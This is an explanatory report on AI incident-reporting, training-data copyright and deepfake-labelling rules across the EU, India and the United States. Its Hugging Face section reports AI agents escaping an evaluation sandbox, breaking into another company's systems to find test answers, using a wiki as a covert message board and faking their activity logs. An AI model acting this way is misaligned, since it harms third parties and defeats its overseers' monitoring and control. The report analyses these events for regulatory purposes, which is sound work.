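A company can plan a model report months ahead, but an incident triggers several reporting deadlines without warning. The company may have to report under AI, cybersecurity and data-protection law at once. The first reports to authorities are due between six hours and 15 days after the company learns of the incident.

### What counts as an incident

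The three American frontier laws have the narrowest definition of a reportable incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that all three define a "critical safety incident" identically and that three of the four categories require actual harm. Those three are access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

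If a thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer normally has nothing to report to these states. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) can be misread as saying that any unauthorised access to weights is reportable. The federal FRONTIER Act would go further than the state laws, since three of its four reporting triggers require no harm.

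The EU's AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". Its definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, and sets specific deadlines. Signatories must report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and the other harms within 15. The deadline for a death is presumably longer than for a cybersecurity breach because it takes longer to establish that a model contributed to it. Meta has not signed the Code, so it has only the Act's vaguer wording to go by.

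India requires reports on the widest range of incidents. CERT-In's directions of April 2022 list about 20 kinds of cyber incident, including unauthorised access to data, attacks on cloud systems and suspicious activity affecting AI systems. Companies, data centres, intermediaries and government bodies must report an incident within six hours of noticing it or being told about it, whether or not it has harmed anyone. CERT-In's guidance extends the rule to foreign companies that serve users in India.

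A breach of personal data triggers separate reporting duties. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company that decides how the data is used must notify a data-protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act has no risk threshold, so the company must tell the Data Protection Board and every affected person about any breach. Under the 2025 rules, this duty does not start until May 2027.

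Cloud providers have reporting duties even when the data and the model belong to a customer. The GDPR requires them to alert the customer without undue delay. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, also requires them to warn a national authority of a significant incident within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally deliver a final report a month after that. India's six-hour rule applies to both the cloud provider and its customer, so one break-in can produce two reports to CERT-In.

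| Rules | Who reports | To whom | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In directions | Companies, data centres, intermediaries | CERT-In | 6 hours |
| NIS2 (EU) | Cloud providers and data centres, among others | National cybersecurity authority | 24 hours, then 72 hours |
| GDPR (EU) | Company that controls the data | Data-protection authority | 72 hours |
| Indian data protection, from May 2027 | Company that controls the data | Data Protection Board and everyone affected | Without delay; details to the Board within 72 hours |
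| AI Act and Code | Provider of a systemic-risk model | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Frontier developer | State regulator | 72 hours |
| California | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| All three states, if people are in imminent danger | Frontier developer | In California, police or another suitable authority | 24 hours |

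All these reporting deadlines depend on what the company knows, so one event can start them running on different days. In California, the time runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. For CERT-In, it runs from when the company notices the incident. Under the GDPR, it runs from when the company is "aware" of the breach, which European authorities take to mean reasonably certain that somebody has compromised personal data. Under the Code, it runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough.

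### A theft of weights and customer data, hour by hour

The following case is invented and set in June 2027, when all these rules should be in force. A large American lab that has signed the EU Code stores its newest model and its users' conversations with a cloud provider. At 09:00 Brussels time on Wednesday 9 June, the provider notices that somebody has copied several terabytes of the lab's files. It tells the lab at 11:00.

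At first neither company knows what the files contain. At 15:00 on Thursday the lab confirms that they include conversations of users in the EU, India and the United States. At noon on Friday it finds that they also include the model's weights.

| Deadline | Who files | With whom | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 9 June, 15:00 | Cloud provider | CERT-In | Somebody copied a customer's files |
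| Wed 9 June, 17:00 | Lab | CERT-In | The same |
| Thu 10 June, 09:00 | Cloud provider | EU cybersecurity authority | The copying was probably malicious |
| Thu 10 June, after 15:00 | Lab | India's Data Protection Board and affected users | Personal data is gone; numbers unclear |
| Sat 12 June, 09:00 | Cloud provider | EU cybersecurity authority | First estimate of severity |
| Sun 13 June, 15:00 | Lab | EU data-protection authority; India's Board (details) | Rough numbers; suspected cause |
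| Wed 16 June | Lab | AI Office | Weights are gone; suspected cause |
| Sat 10 July | Lab | Affected users in California, under its data-breach law | Confirmed cause |

A company with an establishment in the EU can usually deal with one lead data-protection authority, but a company with no establishment there must notify the authority in every member state where affected people live.

On Monday 21 June the investigators find that the thief used a flaw in the provider's software. Both companies had said in their reports that they suspected a stolen password. Every report to a government was due before this discovery, and the only item in the table still outstanding is the notice to Californians.

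Both companies now have to correct the record. The provider can put the right cause in its final report to the EU cybersecurity authority, due on 12 July. The Code requires the lab to update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, which makes an update due by 14 July, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The lab should also correct its reports to CERT-In and the two data-protection authorities. If the flaw exposed other customers' data, each of those customers faces new reporting deadlines that start when it finds out.

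The three frontier laws have not required any report so far, because nobody has been hurt. Suppose that in July a gang uses the stolen model to attack a hospital and a patient dies. Because the theft has now led to a death, the lab must report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. If more patients are in imminent danger, the lab must report within 24 hours. It must also report the death to the AI Office within ten days of learning that its model was involved.

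### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with the usual safeguards reduced. The models, acting as agents, got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected its own agents to the attack. It told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

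The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. California's law was, but Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency office told lawmakers on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Because nobody was injured, only the deception category could have applied.

California's AI law excludes tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena were less sure that the models had deceived OpenAI, because in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their activity. Mission Local notes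 that METR's report in late August found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding makes the case for deception stronger than it was when Snow spoke.

The remaining condition is a materially higher catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest to meet because the damage was small. A regulator could reasonably have found it met, since the escape showed that agents could defeat their developer's controls and attack an outside company. But a law meant to produce information about such events should not require so much information before a report is due.

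European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By that account, OpenAI told the Commission by 21 July, a day after it made the connection and well within the Code's five days. But the officials described bilateral contacts and did not say whether OpenAI had filed a formal incident report. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, KQED reported.

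As written, CERT-In's rule would cover the break-in, because Hugging Face has users in India and the rule's list of reportable incidents includes unauthorised access to computer systems. Neither of OpenAI's main public statements mentions a report to CERT-In. The GDPR would matter mainly to Hugging Face, and only if the "limited private data" that the agents obtained included personal data.

The timing looks much worse if the reporting deadlines started running earlier. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI writes that the leaders of its response to a related problem on 5 July did not know how significant the May activity was. None of the laws clearly settles whether a company has "discovered" an incident when one team sees the signs or only when somebody senior understands them. If one team seeing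 the signs is enough, a company with poor internal communication could miss a deadline before its lawyers know that it applies.

OpenAI's account also changed as it learned more. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release" model. A week later, it explained that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and a few more in other evaluations. The full report on 26 August added the warning signs from May. OpenAI had labelled its July findings preliminary, and the later changes do not suggest that the July statement was dishonest.

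A second case became public in September. Four outside researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had turned a German wiki for software developers into a message board between 11 May and 2 July. They counted 3,103 agents and 14,666 edits, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the case but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether the report was on time.

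### Does the AI Act cover tests of unreleased models?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Legal experts therefore doubt that the Act applies to the summer's incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who disagreed. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

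The official's reading makes practical sense but is hard to find in the Act's text. A company should not be able to avoid the law by keeping its most dangerous models in-house when those models can still break into a European company's servers. But the exemption depends on whether the model has reached the market, and effects in Europe do not put it there. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and prototyping before release, which describes OpenAI's prototype well. The exception for real-world testing does little to support the official's reading either, because the Act defines such testing as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data about a system, and OpenAI had intended to keep its agents inside.

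The Commission's position is much stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes only one of the two models as unreleased, so the exemption for models not yet on the market should not cover Sol. According to OpenAI, the prototype drove the main break-in, while Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI could reply that the version of Sol it tested had weaker safeguards than the one it sells. Even if the Commission lost the argument about prototypes, it could still argue that OpenAI had a duty to report Sol's part.

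How much the EU can see of the industry's riskiest work depends on the same question. Labs usually run their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards. If the critics are right, a lab would not have to tell the AI Office about a serious model escape until it released the model. No court has ruled on this, and Punto Informatico expects it could lead to the first lawsuits between the Commission and AI companies.

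### Investigations and California's lawsuit

In the EU, the only formal step so far has been the AI Office's August requests for information, although Punto Informatico calls them an investigation.

American authorities mostly turned to general consumer law, and the states did not need a frontier AI law to start asking questions. The FTC opened an inquiry, and a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama, one of the 15, announced a subpoena on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

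California served its own subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the two claims. The first alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second alleges that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed or endangered a considerable number of people. Neither claim is under SB 53, which is consistent with the emergency office's view that OpenAI had no duty to report.

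The complaint cites more than 80 occasions during testing when OpenAI lost control of its agents, a number that the company itself gave the attorney general. These incidents may not all have been attacks, but a subpoena or an informal inquiry can reveal many incidents that the reporting law does not require a company to disclose.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each of the two named OpenAI entities would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. A court could count violations differently, such as one for each misleading statement. The state is also asking for court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than the penalties.

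Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on either claim.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would cover the Hugging Face case, but developers would not have to report such conduct to the state unless the legislature also widened the definition of a reportable incident.

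### Whether the deadlines conflict

In the terms used here, the different deadlines diverge but do not conflict, although companies often cite them as an example of conflicting regulation. A company that files everywhere within six hours also meets the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines. It can keep one internal record of the facts and use it to fill in each government's form.

Working to the shortest deadline makes reports less accurate. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity in its own systems, and the company did not connect that activity to Hugging Face until the next day. A report written six hours after the alert would probably have described an internal security problem without mentioning Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents had attacked. If OpenAI had sent the same report to every other authority, they would all have misunderstood the incident at first.

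It makes more sense to send CERT-In a short notice on time and use the extra days the other laws allow. The notice should separate what the company has confirmed from what it suspects, and should leave the cause open if it is unknown. In the invented case, the companies would have had less to correct if they had written "cause under investigation" instead of naming a stolen password. Careful wording also lowers the legal risk. A Commission spokesman said of OpenAI's report on the German wiki that such notifications must be precise and faithful about the measures proposed, and California's lawsuit shows that a state may later examine what a company told the public.

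The rules vary in how well they allow for corrections. NIS2 and the Code provide for later reports, and the GDPR lets a company supply information in stages. California allows a developer to file an amended report but doesn't require it, so an early mistake could stay on the state's file. Where a full report would interfere with containing the incident, Arnold and Llerena suggest that the company send a simple notice first and the details once it has resolved the incident.

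Each additional report takes time away from the response to a break-in, because the people who can explain it are usually the ones trying to stop it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single portal for incident reports under several EU laws and a longer GDPR deadline of 96 hours. The portal would spare companies some duplicate filing inside the EU but would not reduce the reports they owe in India or the American states.

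The rules are more likely to conflict over secrecy than over timing. California lets a company delay notifying affected customers if the police say notice would impede a criminal investigation. India's data-protection rules require notice to every affected person without delay and contain no such exception. If American investigators asked the lab in the example to delay notice for two weeks, it could lawfully do so for its customers in California, but not for its Indian users unless the Indian authorities agreed to wait.

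## Rules on training data

A developer can send each government a different incident report, but customers in every country use a model trained on the same data. No reliable method can remove everything a trained model learned from one source. A filter can stop the model from reproducing a newspaper's articles for users in France, but the developer already copied those articles when it assembled the training set. If one country forbids that copying, the developer has to leave the articles out for everybody, pay for them, train a second model or stay out of that market.

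In the EU, copyright owners can refuse to let developers train AI on their work. In the United States, courts decide case by case whether a developer needed permission. In India, a government committee has proposed paying owners but giving them no right to refuse.

### The EU's opt-out and public summary

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the owner has opted out. Opt-outs for material on the web must be machine-readable. Owners usually put them in robots.txt, a file listing the pages that crawlers should not visit.

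Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and honour these opt-outs. The Act's preamble adds that this duty applies wherever the training took place. A preamble guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, and copyright law normally applies only within a jurisdiction's own territory, so a developer could argue that EU law never governed copying done in Texas, for example. The Commission can answer that the duty is a condition for selling in Europe.

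*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes each of the specific steps that the Code of Practice sets out for meeting the duty. Signatories may not circumvent paywalls or similar barriers, and their crawlers must obey robots.txt and avoid known piracy sites. Signatories also need safeguards against infringing output and a contact point for complaints. The crawling commitments cover crawlers that a signatory runs or commissions, but are less clear about datasets that others collected earlier.

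The Code is voluntary, so foreign companies can sell in the EU without meeting all of its copyright terms, contrary to what Kyrychenko and colleagues write. Companies that did not sign its copyright chapter, such as Meta and xAI, must still honour opt-outs because that duty is in the Act itself.

Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, according to the Commission, quoted in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's July 2025 template covers the types and approximate amounts of data, the main public datasets, and whether the provider used licensed, user or synthetic data. Providers must also name the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies name the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

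A large newspaper could probably find its domain on such a list, but would not learn which articles the developer used. A small local paper might not appear at all. Many firms were slow to publish even this much, so the AI Office sent its formal questions about copyright in August. A rights holder that finds its domain on the list can complain to the developer or sue. Mondaq explains that the Act gives the formal right to complain to the AI Office about a provider's copyright policy to businesses that build on the model, not to rights holders as such.

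### Fair use in the American courts

American copyright law has no opt-out for training. A developer that copies without permission relies on fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. The purpose and the market effect usually decide the case.

Two federal judges in California ruled for developers in June 2025, on different grounds. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup compared training on books to a person reading and remembering them, and found it fair use. But he ruled that fair use did not cover the pirated books Anthropic had downloaded for a permanent library. The company settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Alsup never decided whether a developer may pirate a book solely to train on it, according to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026).

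In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued had no meaningful evidence that its models would flood the market for their books. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that Chhabria also expected such copying to be illegal in many other cases. Authors with better evidence of market harm could therefore win before him.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, using training material based on Westlaw's short case summaries. The court held that this was not fair use because, according to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, ROSS used the summaries for much the same purpose as Westlaw did and could have trained on the court opinions themselves, which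 were free.

The court also counted the loss of a growing market for licensing the summaries as training data. Chhabria had rejected that kind of argument in *Kadrey*. The argument is partly circular, because an owner loses a licence fee only if the law entitles it to charge one. If other courts accept the argument, each new licensing deal between a publisher and a lab will make unlicensed training harder to defend.

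The ruling does not settle whether training chatbots on copyrighted text is fair use. ROSS's tool returned existing passages and wrote nothing new, and Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* notes that the court expressly distinguished it from generative AI. The ruling also does not bind the federal court in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling 12 combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including the New York Times case.

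In September, OpenAI asked Stein to rule that pretraining on news articles is fair use. The Justice Department backed that defence, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Stein had not ruled by early November. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's settlement came to about $3,000 per work before fees, and at that rate OpenAI would owe $32.4 billion. The comparison is rough because Anthropic was paying for pirated books and a court might value a short news item at far less.

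Developers may also face claims over how they processed the text. Weld (2026) reported in *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* that on 4 December the federal appeals court in New York revived two media companies' claims that OpenAI had removed copyright information from their articles.

### California's disclosure law

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training data. It leaves the regulation of copying to federal law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the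 data.

AB 2013 has no penalty clause, so the attorney general would have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted disclosures, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*.

xAI sued instead. It argued that the law compels speech, exposes trade secrets and takes property without compensation. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law while the case continues. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial information that helps customers choose between models, which a state has more freedom to require than other speech. On trade secrets, xAI had described the industry in general terms without showing what was distinctive about its own datasets. It could still bring better evidence, and it has a reasonable complaint that the law reaches systems built before the legislature passed it.

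*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. Even if xAI wins, it will still have to publish a summary for any general-purpose model it sells in the EU, so it would keep less secret than one might assume from the lawsuit. The EU and California summaries overlap, and one document could cover both if it included the list of scraped domains that the EU requires and the dates of collection and first use that California requires.

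### India's proposed licence

In December 2025 a committee under India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published a working paper with the slogan "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment". Under its proposal, developers could train on any lawfully accessed work without the owner's permission. Once they sold a product, they would pay a share of revenue to a new central body, which would pass the money to copyright societies to distribute to owners. A government-appointed committee would set the rates, which courts could review. Bose (2026), in *Sovereign AI vs. global giants*, reports that the committee behind the working paper also recommends back payments for models already trained and commercially successful.

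Owners could not opt out, as BananaIP's *Gen AI, Copyrights, and Hybrid Licensing in India* points out, and authors in fields without a functioning society might receive nothing. The committee had considered an opt-out like the EU's, and Deccan Herald's *A Middle Road to AI Copyright and Creator Rights* summarises the committee's objections. Developers would have too little data if many owners opted out, and if few did, perhaps because owners lacked the technical means, those who had not opted out would go unpaid.

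The proposal has stalled. Public consultation closed on 6 February 2026, and a second paper was due the same month. By October the committee had still not prepared that paper and had fallen silent, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). For now, developers in India owe no royalty under the scheme.

The news agency ANI sued OpenAI for training on its reports and asked the Delhi High Court to stop it until trial. Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July 2026. Indian law permits "fair dealing" for listed purposes, including private use, and Bansal provisionally held that training qualified because only the model had access to the stored articles. Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC's OpenAI-ANI ruling* adds that the court did not find ChatGPT's answers similar enough to ANI's reports to infringe copyright.

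This reading of "private" is surprising, because the company storing the articles sells access to the resulting model to millions of people. But the order is interim, and Mondaq's *ANI Media v. OpenAI* notes that it leaves open whether the same reasoning would cover music, films or literature. ANI has appealed, arguing that the judge in effect imported American fair use. In September the appeal bench asked OpenAI to respond, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). The main suit is also pending.

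OpenAI argued that Indian courts could not hear the training claim because its servers were in the United States, but it lost on this point. Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) explains that Bansal treated storage there as the last step in a process that began with access to ANI's work in India. Foreign developers therefore cannot be sure that training abroad will keep them outside Indian copyright law.

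### A newspaper archive in three markets

Suppose a French publisher with no office in India has two million articles online and has barred AI crawlers in robots.txt since 2025. In February 2027, an American developer that has signed the Code gathers data in Texas for a model it will sell in the EU, India and the United States.

| System | May the developer use the archive without permission? | What would it pay? |
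|---|---|---|
| EU | No | Whatever price the two sides negotiate |
| United States | Possibly, as fair use | Nothing if it wins; damages if it loses |
| India today | Provisionally yes, for news | Nothing |
| India's proposal | Yes, and the publisher could not refuse | A share of revenue, at a rate not yet set |

In the EU, the developer must skip the archive or buy a licence. If it ignores the opt-out, the AI Office can fine it. The publisher's claim in a French court would be less certain to succeed because the copying took place in Texas. The law is also less clear if the developer buys a dataset that somebody else scraped in 2024, before the opt-out existed.

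No American statute makes robots.txt binding on the developer. The developer could copy the open pages and cite *Bartz*, and the publisher would cite the ROSS ruling if it already sells licences to other labs. Circumventing a paywall would be much riskier, since the way Anthropic obtained its books cost it $1.5 billion. The opt-out may still help the publisher against a claim of implied licence. OpenAI argues that websites which did not opt out gave such a licence to the ChatGPT tool that reads live pages, but this publisher did opt out.

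In India, the publisher might not be able to sue in Delhi as ANI did, since ANI could sue there partly because its office is in the city. Under the proposed licence, the publisher would be owed money but would presumably need a copyright society to collect it.

These rules differ but don't conflict. None of them requires a developer to train on the archive, so a company that leaves it out or licenses it for worldwide use can sell in all three markets. In practice, the EU's opt-out then also determines what American and Indian customers get.

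The Indian licence would make this arrangement more expensive. Its price depends on the developer's revenue, not on which works it used. If the rate were 1 percent and the developer had $300 million in qualifying revenue, it would owe $3 million whether or not it used the French archive. A global company would pay for permission it could not fully use, while an Indian start-up selling only at home could train on everything the licence covers.

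### What rights holders and developers argue

Developers' main legal argument is that training extracts patterns from works and does not give readers copies. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, in a filing that Rijo quotes, calls training one of the "most clearly transformative uses" any court has considered. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, replied in the New York case that training serves no transformative purpose, and that such a purpose would not settle the question even if it existed. That reply is strongest when a product replaces its source, as ROSS meant to replace Westlaw, and weaker when a model draws on millions of articles to help someone write a cover letter.

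Developers also argue that they could not afford to license everything. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Bansal agreed that licences from many separate sources would make a large language model "economically unviable". Rights holders answer that a market already exists. Fazal's *Broadcasters push back on DPIIT AI Copyright proposal, warn of market disruption* (2026) reports that Indian broadcasters, responding to the working paper, cited an estimate of $2.62 billion for 2024. However, deals between big publishers and rich labs do not show that a start-up could afford the same terms. A single blanket licence would meet Bansal's objection, but the broadcasters oppose it because it would take away their right to refuse.

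Publishers' most sympathetic argument is that unlicensed use will put local reporters out of work. The National Newspaper Association (2026), whose typical member is a non-daily paper with a circulation of 3,000 to 5,000, makes this warning. Developers can reply that the evidence of harm presented in court has been weak. ANI did not show that it had lost subscribers or revenue, and the writers who sued in *Kadrey* could not show harm to their sales.

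The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side in the New York case. It told the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. Its *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026) warns that a ban on unlicensed training would shut out open-source developers, while a blanket exemption would push publishers to restrict access to more of their work. Distinguishing training from answers fits the likely harm to newspapers. A reader who gets last night's council vote from a chatbot has less reason to buy the paper, whereas using an old article to help a model learn French probably loses the publisher few readers. Developers could also follow a rule about answers country by country, but they cannot do this with a rule about training.

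## Labelling, takedown and blocking by region

A company can change what its image generator produces for users in Delhi without retraining the model, because it applies labels and filters after training. India, the EU and the United States have all made rules for this stage, mostly in response to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. The rules are broadly similar for sexual images of children and non-consenting adults. They differ on who must label ordinary AI images and how quickly platforms must remove illegal ones.

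### India's rules on synthetic media

India's rules took effect on 20 February 2026, ten days after MeitY issued them, and apply to "synthetically generated information". Mondaq's *India's New IT Rules On Synthetic Media* quotes the definition, which covers audio and visual material created or altered by computer so that it appears real and people are likely to mistake it for a real person or event. This includes a photorealistic picture of a flood that never happened, but not text or an obvious cartoon of the prime minister.

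Routine editing such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression is exempt as long as it does not materially change the meaning, according to the ministry's FAQ, quoted in Outlook Money's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling*. Training material and research with illustrative content are also exempt, unless the result is a false document.

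A company whose tool generates synthetic media must take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making illegal content. This includes non-consensual intimate images, deceptive impersonations and material linked to serious crimes, according to PetaPixel's *India Orders Social Media Platforms to Remove Deepfakes Within Three Hours* (2026). Other content that meets the definition of synthetic media must carry a prominent visible label or, for audio, a spoken notice at the start. Where technically feasible, the file must also contain permanent metadata with a unique identifier that traces it to the tool. The company may not let users remove the label or the metadata.

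The ministry's first draft, from October 2025, would have required the label to cover at least 10 percent of the content, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed rules for AI generated content amid deepfake concerns*. The final rules dropped that figure, which makes it much easier to use the same label in other countries.

Social media platforms with more than 5 million users must also ask each uploader whether the material is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label synthetic material. Checking is the hardest of these steps. The platform can read the file's metadata if it is still there. Otherwise, it needs a detector that estimates from the pixels or sound whether the material is synthetic, and such detectors miss some fakes and flag some real photographs.

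The removal deadlines apply to all unlawful content, whether or not AI made it. A platform must remove content within three hours, down from 36, of receiving a court order or a written, reasoned notice from an authorised official. It has two hours, down from 24, to act on complaints about nudity or impersonation, according to NDTV's *From 36 To 3 Hours*. Officials can send their notices through SAHYOG, a central portal that IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) lists among the government's measures.

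A company that neglects these duties risks losing its safe harbour. If somebody sues or prosecutes the company, a court, not the ministry, decides whether the protection applies. The company may therefore not learn for years whether its checks were good enough.

### The EU's transparency duties

Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider of a generative system to mark all synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system professionally, must visibly label deepfakes. It must do the same for AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

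Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes a grace period for older systems. That period ended on 2 December, so every provider must now mark its output.

A teenager who posts a fake video for fun is not a deployer under the EU AI Act, which excludes personal, non-professional use. The EU therefore relies on the provider's hidden mark to identify most AI-generated content made by private individuals, while India also asks the uploader whether the content is AI-generated.

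A voluntary code, separate from the one for general-purpose models, explains how to comply. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. As with the general-purpose code, companies that don't sign must prove compliance in other ways, but here they may have to do so separately to several national authorities. The code also offers deployers an optional EU icon for labels.

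According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, the code generally requires more than one layer of marking because no single technique currently satisfies Article 50 for images, audio and video. The usual layers are signed metadata and an invisible watermark, which is a faint pattern in the image that software can detect.

### The EU's ban on sexual deepfake systems

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking Article 50.

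The ban covers apps built to undress people. It also covers a general image generator if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, lists safeguards such as refusal training, filters on requests and output, and ways to detect and report abuse. Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A single abusive image does not prove a violation, but a provider that learns of a way around its filter must respond.

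Among images of adults, the ban covers only those that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The preamble expressly excludes realistic images of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are covered. The ban therefore does not cover a fake image of a politician in an ordinary bikini, although such images helped prompt it. Other laws, such as those on privacy or harassment, may still forbid them.

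Early enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification apps has focused on the services where people find these tools. On the day the ban began to apply, the European Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

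Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, quoted in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. One day is too little time to judge the ban, but a more lasting problem is that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national authorities responsible for enforcing the Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

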